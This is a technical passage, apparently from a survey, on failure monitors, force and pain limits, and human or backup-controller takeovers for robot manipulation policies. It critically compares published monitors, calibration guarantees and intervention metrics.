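A detection time of 0.33 doesn't show whether the alarm came before the failure. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimate when each LIBERO-10 failure began. On OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came an average of 8% of the rollout before that point, and FIPER's came 49% after it. Failed rollouts lasted 535 frames, so ReAP's lead was about 43 frames, or roughly two seconds at 20 frames a second. On π0, ReAP's alarms were 5% early and FIPER's were 18% late. These averages leave out missed failures, and the estimated starting points are approximate.

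An early alarm isn't always a correct prediction. ReAP flagged about 27% of OpenVLA's successful rollouts, so it probably also raised some false alarms in rollouts that later failed for unrelated reasons. Under the measures used, these alarms count as early detections.

*SAFE* reports a more extreme case. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the monitor flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved. The monitor may have learned which tasks or starting positions are difficult. Such a signal is useful for deciding whether to begin a task, but it can't show when something starts to go wrong during the task, such as a glass slipping.

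### What the thresholds guarantee

These papers call a monitor calibrated when its threshold comes from successful rollouts. At best, such a threshold limits false alarms but not missed failures, as Römer and colleagues acknowledge. *SAFE* is less careful and treats a score outside the band as a failure with "nominal confidence" of 1 − α, where α is the false-alarm target. This confuses the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false.

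FIPER's false-alarm rates exceeded their targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%. Its best results came from a threshold with no guarantee on the false-alarm rate, which caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes. The threshold with a guarantee caught 72% of failures and still flagged 16% of successes, probably because many test rollouts had deliberately unfamiliar conditions, such as blocks of a different size. The real tasks also had only 10 calibration rollouts, too few to support most of the targets.

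ReAP has no finite-sample guarantee. Even if each of its two scores met the target false-alarm rate exactly, the combined rate could be twice the target. In one run with a target of 15% for each score, ReAP flagged 21 of 75 successes with OpenVLA (28%) and 3 of 90 with π0 (3%). The target does not determine how many failures ReAP misses, which in this run was 13 of 75 with OpenVLA (17%) and 9 of 60 with π0 (15%).

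A threshold also doesn't determine the right response. If ReAP's predictor raises an alarm while the scene still looks normal, the robot could discard the proposed movement and ask the policy for another. If the detector raises an alarm because a cup has already tipped over, a new movement may not be enough. Liu and colleagues only recorded the alarms, and the rollouts in *SAFE* also ran without intervention. These experiments therefore show how each attempt ended when the robot carried on, but not whether stopping or replanning would have prevented a failure. They support Kim and colleagues' description of uncertainty-triggered intervention as "immature".

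### New tasks and new policies

SAFE is designed to work on tasks absent from its training data. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, its AUROC was 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. On a real Franka arm, with 13 tasks and 60 rollouts of each, its AUROC fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones. *SAFE* suggests that failures on the real tasks were too varied to share a pattern. SAFE also exceeded its false-alarm target on new tasks in three of the five test settings.

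ReAP also performed poorly on new tasks. Trained on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other three, it had a time-weighted accuracy of 0.568, only slightly better than the 0.5 that a monitor would score by never raising an alarm. The other monitors scored between 0.523 and 0.556, and the variation between runs was larger than ReAP's lead. Liu and colleagues also set the thresholds using successful rollouts of the new tasks, so an engineer would have to collect such rollouts for each new task before using the monitor.

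New conditions can cause false alarms even when the task stays the same. When Xu and colleagues started the towel-folding robot with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula beside it, most monitors flagged nearly every rollout at thresholds set under ordinary conditions. Successful attempts were often slower and jerkier than usual, so their scores were high too. Thresholds based on successes in the new conditions worked better. In simulation, thresholds set before a 10-centimetre camera shift still worked after it.

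ReAP transferred better to a new policy than to a new task. Trained and calibrated on OpenVLA, it had a time-weighted accuracy of 0.746 on π0, compared with 0.780 when trained on π0 itself. Trained on π0 and tested on OpenVLA, it scored 0.629, compared with 0.701 when trained on OpenVLA. ReAP can transfer between policies because it uses only camera images and proposed movements. SAFE depends on the policy's internal features, so a new policy requires new training rollouts, including failures.

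## Measurements of contact: force limits and predicted collisions

The monitors in the previous section used camera images, planned movements or a policy's internal features. Force and touch sensors instead measure how hard the robot is pressing. To get from a reading of 40 newtons at the rim of the glass to a risk, someone also has to find out what that force does to a glass or a finger, and how bad that would be.

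### Force, pressure, impulse and slip

Unlike a force reading, pressure (force divided by area) shows how concentrated the contact is. A force of 40 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres produces 4 newtons per square centimetre, but the same force through an edge of 1 square centimetre produces 40 newtons per square centimetre. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, found that pain began at average pressures between 22 and 113 newtons per square centimetre, depending on the body part.

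Impulse is force multiplied by time, so 40 newtons for a tenth of a second is 4 newton-seconds. It determines how much a bump changes an object's speed, so it helps predict whether the robot's elbow will knock the glass over. Slip is the movement of an object against the fingertips. A glass usually slips because the grip is too weak, so checking for too much force won't detect it.

Turning any of these quantities into a risk requires a model of damage. For glasses, breakage tests like those described earlier can supply one. Researchers can't run such tests on people's hands, so they measure pain instead.

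### The pain studies behind ISO/TS 15066

The best-known limits for human contact are in ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO, 2016), a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain that under this specification unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and even slight injuries are unacceptable.

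The specification lists limits for 29 places on the body, but the evidence for them is uneven. Some of the pressure limits come from a study of 100 people and apply only to the kind of contact it tested, clamping by a small metal block with rounded edges. The limits for impacts and for clamping by blunt surfaces are estimates from the literature, and Behrens and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

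To replace those estimates, they tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. For clamping, a device pressed into the spot at one millimetre per second until the person released it at the first slight pain. For impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms struck a little faster each time until the person said it hurt. The subjects wore sleep masks and headphones so they wouldn't tense up before a blow. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so the resulting model lets an engineer set a limit for a particular mix of workers.

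A limit of this kind already includes a probability of pain. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* applied impacts to 37 people, fitted a curve to the forces at which pain began, and reported the 75th percentile, the force at which three quarters of people would already feel pain. Pain thresholds also vary widely between people. Among the 40 men, the body part with the lowest average threshold had a mean of 23.7 newtons and a standard deviation of 16.7.

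Pain is also only a stand-in for injury. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, explicitly assume that pain begins before mild injury does. That seems reasonable for the healthy adults who usually take part in such studies, but less so for frail people or children. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, give the example of a robot working near a premature infant's head, which would require evidence specific to that infant's vulnerability.

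### Brief and sustained contact

ISO/TS 15066 allows a sustained force of 140 newtons on a hand or finger, and twice that in a brief impact. Sustained contact and brief impacts also need different responses.

When a robot clamps a hand, the force builds slowly and then stays constant once the robot has stopped. Responding to every alarm by stopping would keep the hand trapped, so in this case the robot has to open its gripper or back away.

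In an impact, the force peaks almost immediately. Behrens and colleagues use a simplified model in which tissue behaves like a spring:

peak force ≈ v × √(m × c),

where v is the impact speed, m is the moving mass and c is the stiffness of the tissue. With a mass of 6.5 kilograms, a speed of 0.4 metres per second and an assumed stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the peak is about 280 newtons. Doubling the speed doubles it. In this model the peak comes 15 milliseconds after first touch, before a policy that sends 20 commands a second can send another one. The robot therefore has to limit impacts in advance, by moving slowly or by having a light arm.

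ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The Robot Report notes that the standard's first part now includes requirements for collaborative robots that used to be in ISO/TS 15066. ISO/TS 15066 is still in force, but ISO has listed it as due for revision since June 2025. It doesn't apply to non-industrial robots, such as those in home kitchens, although ISO suggests that its principles may be useful for them.

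### A human limit on a stove button

Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) used SPECOLA, a tool that checks simulated rollouts against written rules, to apply the 140-newton limit to robots that were not touching people. In one task, the robot had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 rollouts, and 42 of those successes exceeded 140 newtons. π0.5 succeeded in all 50, and 47 of those exceeded the limit. Every time the force exceeded the limit, one of the robot's fingers was pressing the stove button.

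Some of these were brief rises and others were long presses, so Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote a rule with two parts. The force f must stay below 280 newtons, and whenever it rises above 140 it must drop back below 140 within half a second. The tool also computes a margin in newtons at each moment:

min(280 − f, the highest value of 140 − f in the last 0.5 seconds).

If the robot presses with a steady 150 newtons, the margin stays positive at first, because the window still includes the moment before the press. After half a second, the margin falls to −10 and the rollout breaks the rule.

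Fifteen of OpenVLA-OFT's successes and 12 of π0.5's broke the new rule. Of these violations, 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's and 9 of π0.5's involved sustained presses, and the rest were single readings above 280 newtons. The change of rule cut OpenVLA-OFT's violation rate from 86% to 31% and π0.5's from 94% to 24%, so a violation count is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

A pain limit for hands is a poor measure of damage to a button. The button might crack at 60 newtons or survive 500, and the simulation didn't test how much force it can withstand. The limit would be more relevant if someone's finger could get between the robot and the button. A policy that regularly presses this hard might well do the same with a finger in the way, so the result is a useful warning for shared kitchens, but it isn't evidence that these rollouts were unsafe.

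The tool also reads the force only once per command, which is every 50 milliseconds in this simulator. In the spring model, the 6.5-kilogram impact lasts about 29 milliseconds, so it could fall between two readings. Behrens and colleagues sampled their pendulum impacts 10,000 times a second.

### Completing the task without pressing too hard

Human limits are more appropriate when the robot's job is to touch a person. He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, simulated robots that touch, push and scrub a person with soft tissue and movable joints, as a bathing robot would. They set the force limits at 35% of the clamping forces that Behrens and colleagues give for the onset of pain, which is 35 newtons on the arm and 21 on the abdomen. They ran each method 140 times.

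| Method | Completed | Completed within the force limit, on the right body part | Median peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted movements chosen by a language model | 72.9% | 56.4% | 19.5 N |
| VoxPoser | 27.9% | 27.9% | 1.5 N |
| π0.5, with no training for this task | 0.7% | 0% | 15.4 N |

The scripted method completed by far the most tasks and also pressed hardest. VoxPoser, which plans movements from a three-dimensional map of where the arm should go, never exceeded the force limit in an otherwise successful attempt. This was mostly because its pushes and scrubs were too weak to complete the tasks, so low force doesn't prove skill. π0.5 touched the wrong part of the body every time it made contact, which a force limit alone wouldn't detect.

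The drop from 72.9% to 56.4% depends on the 35% allowance, which He and colleagues present as cautious rather than calibrated. If they had allowed the full pain limit, the scripted method would have fallen only to 72.1%. Their simulated tissue also matches measurements from a care manikin, not people.

### Thresholds with other purposes

Robot researchers also use much lower thresholds that are unrelated to pain. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to protect objects and the robot. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses two to label collisions in its data.

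| Threshold | Used by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 30 N in three readings in a row | Zhang and colleagues | end a trial before something breaks |
| 0.005 N s within one 4-millisecond step | Shan and colleagues | mark where an unwanted contact begins |
| 1 N s over the whole contact | Shan and colleagues | count only collisions that are clear in a recording |

Zhang and colleagues require three readings so that sensor noise doesn't end a trial, but this also means that a short, real spike in force doesn't end one. They describe 30 newtons as a typical safe force but don't derive it from tests of what the objects can withstand. Under this limit, the VLAs they tested succeeded in only 9.9% of simulated trials on average.

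One way to limit contact force is to make the arm softer instead of stopping it. In one system, a vision-language model sets the arm's stiffness about once a second, and a controller running 1,000 times a second can cut it to as little as a fifth of that value when the force gets too high. An arm with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre that is stuck 3 centimetres short of its target presses with 30 newtons, or 6 newtons at a fifth of that stiffness. This method raised the average success rate to only 17.3%.

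The two labels in *WAtcher* differ by a factor of 200 in impulse, but they measure it over different times, and neither measures whether a contact would hurt. The low label corresponds to an average force of 1.25 newtons during one simulation step, so it catches even a grazing touch. A contact lasting a tenth of a second reaches the high label's threshold at an average force of 10 newtons. Shan and colleagues train their monitor on the low label so that it will recognize the start of a contact and err on the side of caution. They use the high label for test questions because a barely visible touch would make the right answer debatable.

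The same force can also indicate either success or failure. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoTacWAM* that a plug meets strong resistance both when it slides into place and when it hits the panel beside the socket. Their detector therefore scores the recent history of force and movement, and reports a failure only if the score stays high for a while. In recorded insertion attempts, it detected 95% of failures. When the robot used it to trigger up to five retries, insertion success rose from 50% to 80%, with 20 trials in each condition.

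The system also sorts contact into "light", "medium" and "high", but these are the lower, middle and upper thirds of the forces in the training data. If all the training objects were delicate and handled with little force, contact labeled "high" would still be gentle.

### Predicting a bad contact before it happens

A force sensor can't report a contact before it happens. If the gripper is about to close on the edge of the glass, the robot needs a prediction. Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, make one half a second before the gripper closes:

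1. Take the latest images from three cameras and the movements that the policy has already planned.
2. Use a learned model to predict, in compressed form, what the cameras would show half a second after the gripper closes.
3. Convert that prediction into a failure score between 0 and 1 with a logistic regression, fitted on labelled grasps.
4. Abort the grasp if the score exceeds a threshold chosen for the task.

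The whole calculation takes about 22 milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a real two-armed robot, which paused for five seconds whenever the monitor signaled an abort and then continued the grasp. This let them see how each interrupted attempt would have ended, which isn't possible with most deployed systems.

| Task | Failures caught | Successes flagged | AUROC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
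| Grasp a cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0.960 | 0.487 |
| Grasp a box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 0.966 | 0.022 |
| Grasp a pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 0.930 | 0.519 |
| Grasp a towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.904 | 0.613 |

Overall, the monitor caught 87% of failures and flagged 12% of successes. Predicting the result helped, since a version that scored only the current images had a lower AUROC on every task. But almost half of these grasps failed, and in a kitchen where only 2% fail, only about one alarm in eight would be correct at the same rates.

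The paper presents the score as a probability of failure, but the thresholds show that it shouldn't be read as one. The monitor aborts a box grasp at a score of 2.2% but lets a towel grasp continue at 60%. As with ReAP, the training reweights failures and successes, and the paper doesn't check whether the scores are calibrated.

Shan and colleagues also let the robot act on the prediction. Their policy already contains a model that predicts future video, which their monitor, Safe-Guard, uses to preview each batch of movements. If the predicted risk is too high, the arm backs away and the policy generates a different batch.

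In 400 simulated trials on familiar tasks, Safe-Guard cut the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%. The paper's own version of ContactGuard, set to reject the same share of movements, cut it to 15.3%. In a smaller test, rejecting movements at random barely helped, so the benefit came from choosing the right ones to reject. On four unfamiliar tasks, the reduction was smaller, from 29.8% to 17.3%. On a real arm, with scenes arranged to cause accidents, hazards fell from 43 to 6 in 60 runs.

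This evidence shows that acting on an alarm can prevent accidents, which the recorded alarms in the previous section couldn't show. However, the simulated counts use the low contact label, so a hazardous trial in simulation may involve only a light touch. For the real arm, two observers counted the hazards from video without knowing whether Safe-Guard was on.

A conventional geometric check, given the exact positions of everything in the simulation, reduced the number of trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11 out of 400. The number in which an object slipped or fell dropped only from 56 to 49 with this check, but to 25 with Safe-Guard. The robot at the sink would benefit from both the geometric check and Safe-Guard.

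### Putting forces and probabilities on one scale

Pagliarani and colleagues propose expressing a force as a margin:

margin = 1 − F / F_max,

where F is the force and F_max is the limit for that contact. Forty newtons on a hand with a limit of 140 gives a margin of 0.71. The same 40 newtons on a glass with a limit of 30 gives −0.33. The sign shows whether the contact is within its limit, but the size doesn't show how bad it is, because a margin of −0.33 could mean a chipped glass or a bruised finger.

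The robot predicts the smallest margin below the force limit during an action, then finds a lower bound that the real margin will fall below in at most, say, 5% of trials. It acts only if that bound is positive, and otherwise uses a fallback. This puts the force limit in the same form as the other signals, which already describe the probability of an event.

Conformal prediction could supply the bound. Suppose an engineer records 99 placements, and in 95 of them the peak force is no more than 12 newtons above the prediction. With a limit of 30 newtons, the robot can proceed when the predicted force is 15 newtons, since 15 + 12 = 27, but not when it is 20. As with the camera contracts, the 12-newton margin may no longer hold if a new policy moves the robot differently.

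A damage curve allows a finer comparison. Suppose the robot expects a force of 20 newtons with probability 0.9 and 40 newtons with probability 0.1, and 1% of glasses break at 20 newtons and 60% at 40. The chance of a break is then

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 6.9%.

With the earlier losses of 20 for a broken glass and 1 for a question that always prevents the break, the robot should ask. This calculation suits objects well. Pushing a stuck drawer with more force than usual may be worth a scratch, and the owner can decide how much a scratch matters.

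It is much less suitable for contact with a person's hand. Under a 5% bound, a robot that makes 20 placements a day beside someone could exceed the force limit once a day on average. The predictions are also least reliable for rare accidents, and a large enough reward for finishing the task could outweigh a small estimated chance of hurting someone. For contact with people, the force limit should therefore stay outside the trade-off between risk and reward, like CATWAY's cap on unsafe instructions.

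Choosing the force limit still requires a judgement about how many people may feel pain, but people can make that judgement in advance, without the pressure of a half-finished task. The force limit protects the hand only as reliably as the sensor and brakes that enforce it. The robot also needs a speed limit, because the first peak in an impact's force comes too soon for a force sensor to prevent.

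## Experiments on handing control to a person or a backup controller

Once a signal shows that a robot shouldn't continue alone, a person can take over the controls or a backup controller can override the policy. Many methods for timing a takeover come from robot learning research in which a person corrects a policy while it runs and the corrections become new training data.

### Takeovers during learning

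A person who decides when to step in has to watch the robot constantly. Having the robot request help frees the person to do something else, but the robot then needs a rule for when to ask. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) bases this rule on two signals, novelty and risk. Novelty is how much several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the demonstrations, disagree about the next movement. Risk is one minus an estimated probability of completing the task, and is meant to identify moments that are familiar but difficult, such as threading a ring over a peg.

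The user sets a budget for how often the robot gets help, for example at 1% of time steps, rather than a risk threshold. The method sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited exceed it. In simulation, novelty triggered a takeover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, so together they used nearly twice the budget. A budget also doesn't account for what is at stake. A clumsy policy and a skilled one lead to about the same number of requests, whereas an expected-loss threshold would produce more for the clumsy one.

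After training, the policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when the person had chosen when to step in and 48 for LazyDAgger, an earlier method in which the robot asks. But it needed more of the person's work. A successful training episode took 44 human actions on average, against 13 for LazyDAgger, though in fewer takeovers (0.88 against 1.46). Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

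burden = number of takeovers × (L + human actions per takeover),

where L is the delay from switching control, in time steps. With these averages, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than LazyDAgger only if L is more than about 52 steps. At 20 steps a second that is 2.6 seconds, and someone who has to put down a knife and find the controls could easily take longer.

A threshold can also go out of date when the person changes how they want the task done. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents ConformalDAgger, which puts an interval around each movement the robot proposes and has the robot ask for help when the interval is too wide. Each time the person demonstrates a movement, the method widens the interval if that movement fell outside it and narrows it slightly if not. Because the person responds only some of the time, the method divides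 each adjustment by the probability of getting a response, which gives rarer feedback more weight.

In a simulation where the person changed their mind about where a cup should go, the share of steps with human help rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger. It stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which relies mainly on disagreement between copies of the policy. The simulated person stepped in at random 20% of the time, whether or not the robot asked. When the robot's starting position changed, ConformalDAgger did no better than EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger guarantees only how often its prediction interval contains the person's movement in the long run, and the researchers tuned the interval width that triggers a request for help by hand.

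### Acting, asking or requesting a correction

If the person's instruction is unclear, a question is enough. If the policy can't get a glass into the dishwasher at all, no answer will help, and someone has to show it how. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, separate these cases with a method called uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS):

1. The policy generates ten candidate movement sequences.
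2. A learned model predicts what the cameras would show during each one.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in words, such as "the robot puts the glass on the drying rack". The program merges duplicates and adds "none of the above".
4. Another vision-language model lists what the person might have meant, gives each meaning a probability, and scores the options separately under each meaning. An option's final score is the average of these scores, weighted by the probabilities of the meanings.
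5. A conformal cut-off removes the options with low scores.
6. If a single movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a correction, and a person steers the arm by remote control.

Suppose all ten candidates end at the drying rack, and the model gives a 60% chance that the person meant the rack and a 40% chance that they meant the dishwasher. "Drying rack" then scores about 0.6 and "none of the above" about 0.4, so both options remain and the robot asks the person. If the person answers "the dishwasher", only "none of the above" remains, and the robot requests a correction. A model that only picked the best of the ten candidates would have chosen the drying rack.

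KnowNo assumes that the arm can carry out whatever the planner chooses, but here the options are predicted results of the policy's own movements. The cut-off comes from 80 recorded scenarios, with a target of 85%. Each scenario contributes its lowest score, as in KnowNo, but here that is the lowest score among all acceptable options. All of them should therefore stay on the list, which gives the robot a reason to ask instead of guessing.

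The table gives the share of each rollout's steps in which a person intervened, averaged over 40 trials per task. In HG-DAgger, the person watches and decides when to step in.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin (real arm) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Insert a block (real arm) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

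EnsembleDAgger triggers a help request whenever the candidate movements vary too much, even if all of them would work. UPS avoids these unneeded requests by comparing the results of the movements instead.

However, the rates for UPS count each question as one step of intervention. Suppose a rollout lasts 100 steps and the robot asks one question in each of the 20 trials with an ambiguous instruction. If each question counted as ten steps, the rate for the block would rise from 0.05 to 0.095, above HG-DAgger's 0.06. But HG-DAgger's rate leaves out the effort of watching every attempt.

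Asking questions improved the results when instructions were ambiguous. The arm put the cup in the right bin in 50% of trials when an uncalibrated model chose the movement, 65% when the robot could ask, and 80% after training on the corrections. Across clear and ambiguous instructions, the final success rate was 85% for the cup, 72.5% for the block and 67.5% for the nut. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the difficulty of predicting precise contact. Their guarantee assumes that the predicted images and the descriptions are correct, so it is weakest for tasks that need precise contact, such as fitting a glass between the wires of a rack.

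### Learning when to request help

UPS needs several large models, whereas Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tried in *INSIGHT* to use the token probabilities of a single VLA, π0-FAST, to trigger requests for help. They recorded each token's entropy, negative log probability and two other uncertainty measures, then trained a small network to compute a score for needing help from the whole sequence.

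The study compared two kinds of training label. For strong labels, an expert marked every step where the robot's movement didn't advance the task. Weak labels recorded only whether the whole rollout succeeded, so the network had to learn which steps in a failure mattered.

The baseline is a conformal threshold on the average entropy, with a target of missing at most 20% of the steps that needed help. Unlike most of the earlier monitors' thresholds, this one limits missed failures, because its calibration data included steps marked as needing help. The table compares the triggers with the expert's step labels on a real arm, first in familiar conditions and then with objects moved or replaced.

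| Trigger | Needed help caught | Alarms that were right | Accuracy | Caught, new conditions | Accuracy, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong labels | 78% | 80% | 89% | 43% | 69% |
| Weak labels | 19% | 85% | 76% | 10% | 59% |
| Conformal threshold | 82% | 32% | 48% | 75% | 50% |

The conformal threshold met its target in familiar conditions but still did poorly, because average entropy barely distinguishes steps that need help from steps that don't. To catch 82% of the steps that needed help, it had to flag most steps. Judging by the averages in the table, it flagged roughly 64% of the steps that needed no help, compared with 7% for the network trained on strong labels. When the test counted whole rollouts, the same threshold flagged all of them, including the successful ones, because each step was another chance for a false alarm.

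Karli and colleagues conclude that a trigger has to use the sequence of uncertainties instead of a single value. Their results support this but don't show that conformal prediction is unsuitable. An engineer could put a conformal threshold on the network's output to limit missed failures with far fewer false alarms. Such a limit would be useful because, in new conditions, the network trained on strong labels missed more than half of the steps that needed help.

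The robot made far fewer requests in successful rollouts with weak labels (0.12 per rollout) than with strong labels (0.71). But in failed rollouts, the first request came later with weak labels, after about 7.9 steps instead of 5.6. The experiment compared requests with labels and didn't measure how many failures a person could have prevented by responding.

A robot can also hand over control at a fixed stage of the task, whatever its confidence. *Assistron* (2026) gives the user control when the arm moves from reaching to fine contact. The user can anticipate this handover more easily than an uncertainty alarm, but has to help even when the policy would have succeeded alone.

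### Declining a route after damage

A robot may be able to choose a safer plan before it starts to move, instead of handing over control. In Iqbal and Kumar's example, a damaged robot can take a direct route over hazards, a mixed route or a long, gentle detour. The numbers below are from that example.

| Prediction | Direct | Mixed | Detour | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that this is the best choice | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
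| Probability of completing the route | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The confidences add up to 1 because they are divided among the available routes. The detour gets only 0.25 because it is slow, although the robot would almost certainly complete it. Confidence in the mixed route could fall to 0.4 if an equally good route became available, even though the mixed route would be no harder. A route's completion probability doesn't depend on the other routes. The direct route's is 0.41, the product of the chances of crossing its three hazards (0.71 × 0.85 × 0.68).

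When the user requires more safety, a planner that has only the confidences can raise the margin by which an option must beat declining. If 0.62 is no longer enough, the robot declines the mission. A planner with the completion probabilities can instead reject the mixed route and take the detour.

This explains the earlier result for the four-legged robot, where outcome predictions cut declined missions from about 32% to 7–8% at the 5% limit. On a humanoid, the predictions cut declined missions from 57% to 35–36%. The gap widened on new terrain combinations that the calibration didn't cover. The share of missions declined there was 7–8% with outcome predictions and 49% without them on the four-legged robot, and 35–39% with them and 82% without them on the humanoid.

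Part of the gap came from how Iqbal and Kumar trained the confidences. When they added a penalty for infeasible routes, the best version declined only 8% on the four-legged robot and 41% on the humanoid. But the best penalty changed with the risk limit, so a user who wanted a stricter limit might have to retrain the model. They didn't test a policy that takes the risk limit as an input, which might do as well as outcome predictions. They also assembled the routes from recordings of simulated robots crossing single stretches of terrain, so no robot walked a complete route.

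### Overrides by filters and shields

While a robot is moving, a person may be too slow to help. A safety filter works like the action gate described earlier and changes a motor command only when necessary. Many filters rely on a backup manoeuvre such as braking. They let a command through if the robot could still use the backup afterwards to reach a safe state.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) points out that a filter based on braking has to look further ahead than the time the robot needs to stop. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s and decelerating at 2 m/s² takes 0.25 s and about 6 cm to stop. A filter that looks only 0.1 s ahead can approve a movement that makes a collision unavoidable.

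The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a limitation of the whole approach. These filters often check whether the backup is feasible, not whether the policy would stay safe if it continued, so a filter may override a policy that was about to slow down by itself.

A filter can also override a person. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), an operator remotely controlling a humanoid operated the right switch, then deliberately moved towards the wrong one. The robot never operated the wrong switch in 12 attempts, and in 11 of them the filter triggered an automatic return.

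A shield is similar, but it restricts which actions the robot may choose. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built one for a simulated robot that stands in for a taxiing aeroplane. The robot can go straight, left or right, and its position and heading fall into 15 possible states. The shield works as follows:

1. For each state and action, calculate the lowest probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within the next few steps, assuming the best possible choices afterwards.
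2. Allow the action in that state only if this probability is at most λ.
3. While the robot is moving, use conformal prediction to turn each camera image into a set of states that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability.
4. Allow only the actions that are permitted in every state in the set.

Suppose the image fits two states. In one, the robot may go straight or right, and in the other, it may go straight or left. The shield then allows the robot only to go straight. If the image also fits a state near the right-hand edge, where only a left turn is allowed, the three states have no allowed action in common and the robot is stuck. It can then take another image, halt or call a person.

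Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% enlarged the sets of states, so the robot left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. Compared with an ordinary shield that used only the single best state estimate from the camera, the robot completed more runs at 95% coverage but fewer at the higher levels, where part of the drop in failures came from stopping early.

The guarantees are weaker than the method's name suggests. For a robot that always knows its true state and never gets stuck, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of failure within n steps is at most

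1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, the bound is 96% for 30 steps. Lowering it to 5% would require a λ of about 0.0017. They haven't proved a bound for a robot that relies on a camera. Even with 95% coverage, the set doesn't contain the true state for an average of 1.5 images in 30. As with the camera contracts, calibration images collected without the shield may not represent what the robot sees once the shield is in use.

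### The price of a weak signal

*Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) tested safeguards on a much poorer signal, recordings of brain activity from nine people who imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. Four decoders translated these recordings into commands to grasp, release, move or rotate. The decoders were right only 27% to 46% of the time, when guessing would be right 25% of the time, but their average confidence was 56% to 73%.

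The safeguards stopped a command if the decoder was too uncertain, the signal was noisy, the decoded command kept changing or the resulting plan was impossible. They stopped 52% of commands from the best decoder and 71% from the worst. These decoders were wrong 54% and 73% of the time, so even perfect safeguards would have had to stop that many commands. Because safeguards can't replace a wrong command with the right one, a person using the worst decoder would have to repeat most commands several times.

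The paper reports a "safety rate" of 94% to 97%, but this is the share of the safeguards' decisions that were correct, including decisions to let correct commands through. Combined with the accuracy and intervention rates, it implies that 8% to 10% of the commands the robot carried out were still wrong. By the same definition, stopping every command would score 54% to 73%. For three of the four decoders, that beats the best result from a threshold on confidence alone.

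The high safety rate is also hard to explain. Low confidence was the most common reason for stopping a command, but with the best decoder, commands given about 17% confidence were right 57% of the time, while those given about 93% were right 51% of the time. The result needs repeating with a live robot before anyone relies on it.

### What counts as an intervention

These studies report intervention rates, but they count different things.

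| Study | An intervention is | Counted as a share of | Cost of an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoque and colleagues | a switch to human control | time steps | switching delay plus human actions |
| Zhao and colleagues | an action supplied by a person | time steps | one step |
| Yuan and colleagues | a corrected step or a question | steps in each rollout | one step, even for a question |
| Karli and colleagues | a request for help | policy decisions | none assigned |
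| Iqbal and Kumar | a declined mission | missions offered | zero in the risk limit, reported separately |
| *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* | a changed command | eligible control cycles | none assigned |
| Kim and Parker Jones | a stopped command | commands | none in the safety rate |

In a ten-second attempt to place the glass, with 100 control cycles a second, a backup controller might take over once for one second. The intervention rate would be 10% if the engineer counts cycles under backup control, 0.1% if they count switches to the backup per cycle, and 100% if they count attempts with an intervention.

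The tasks also differ. Yuan and colleagues made half of their instructions ambiguous, while Iqbal and Kumar deliberately damaged their robots. Even within one study, the rate can depend on the set-up. The electrical-switching filter changed 8.45% of commands in one arrangement of the equipment and 26.78% in another. According to the paper, these figures measure how often the filter acts, not how hard the task is.

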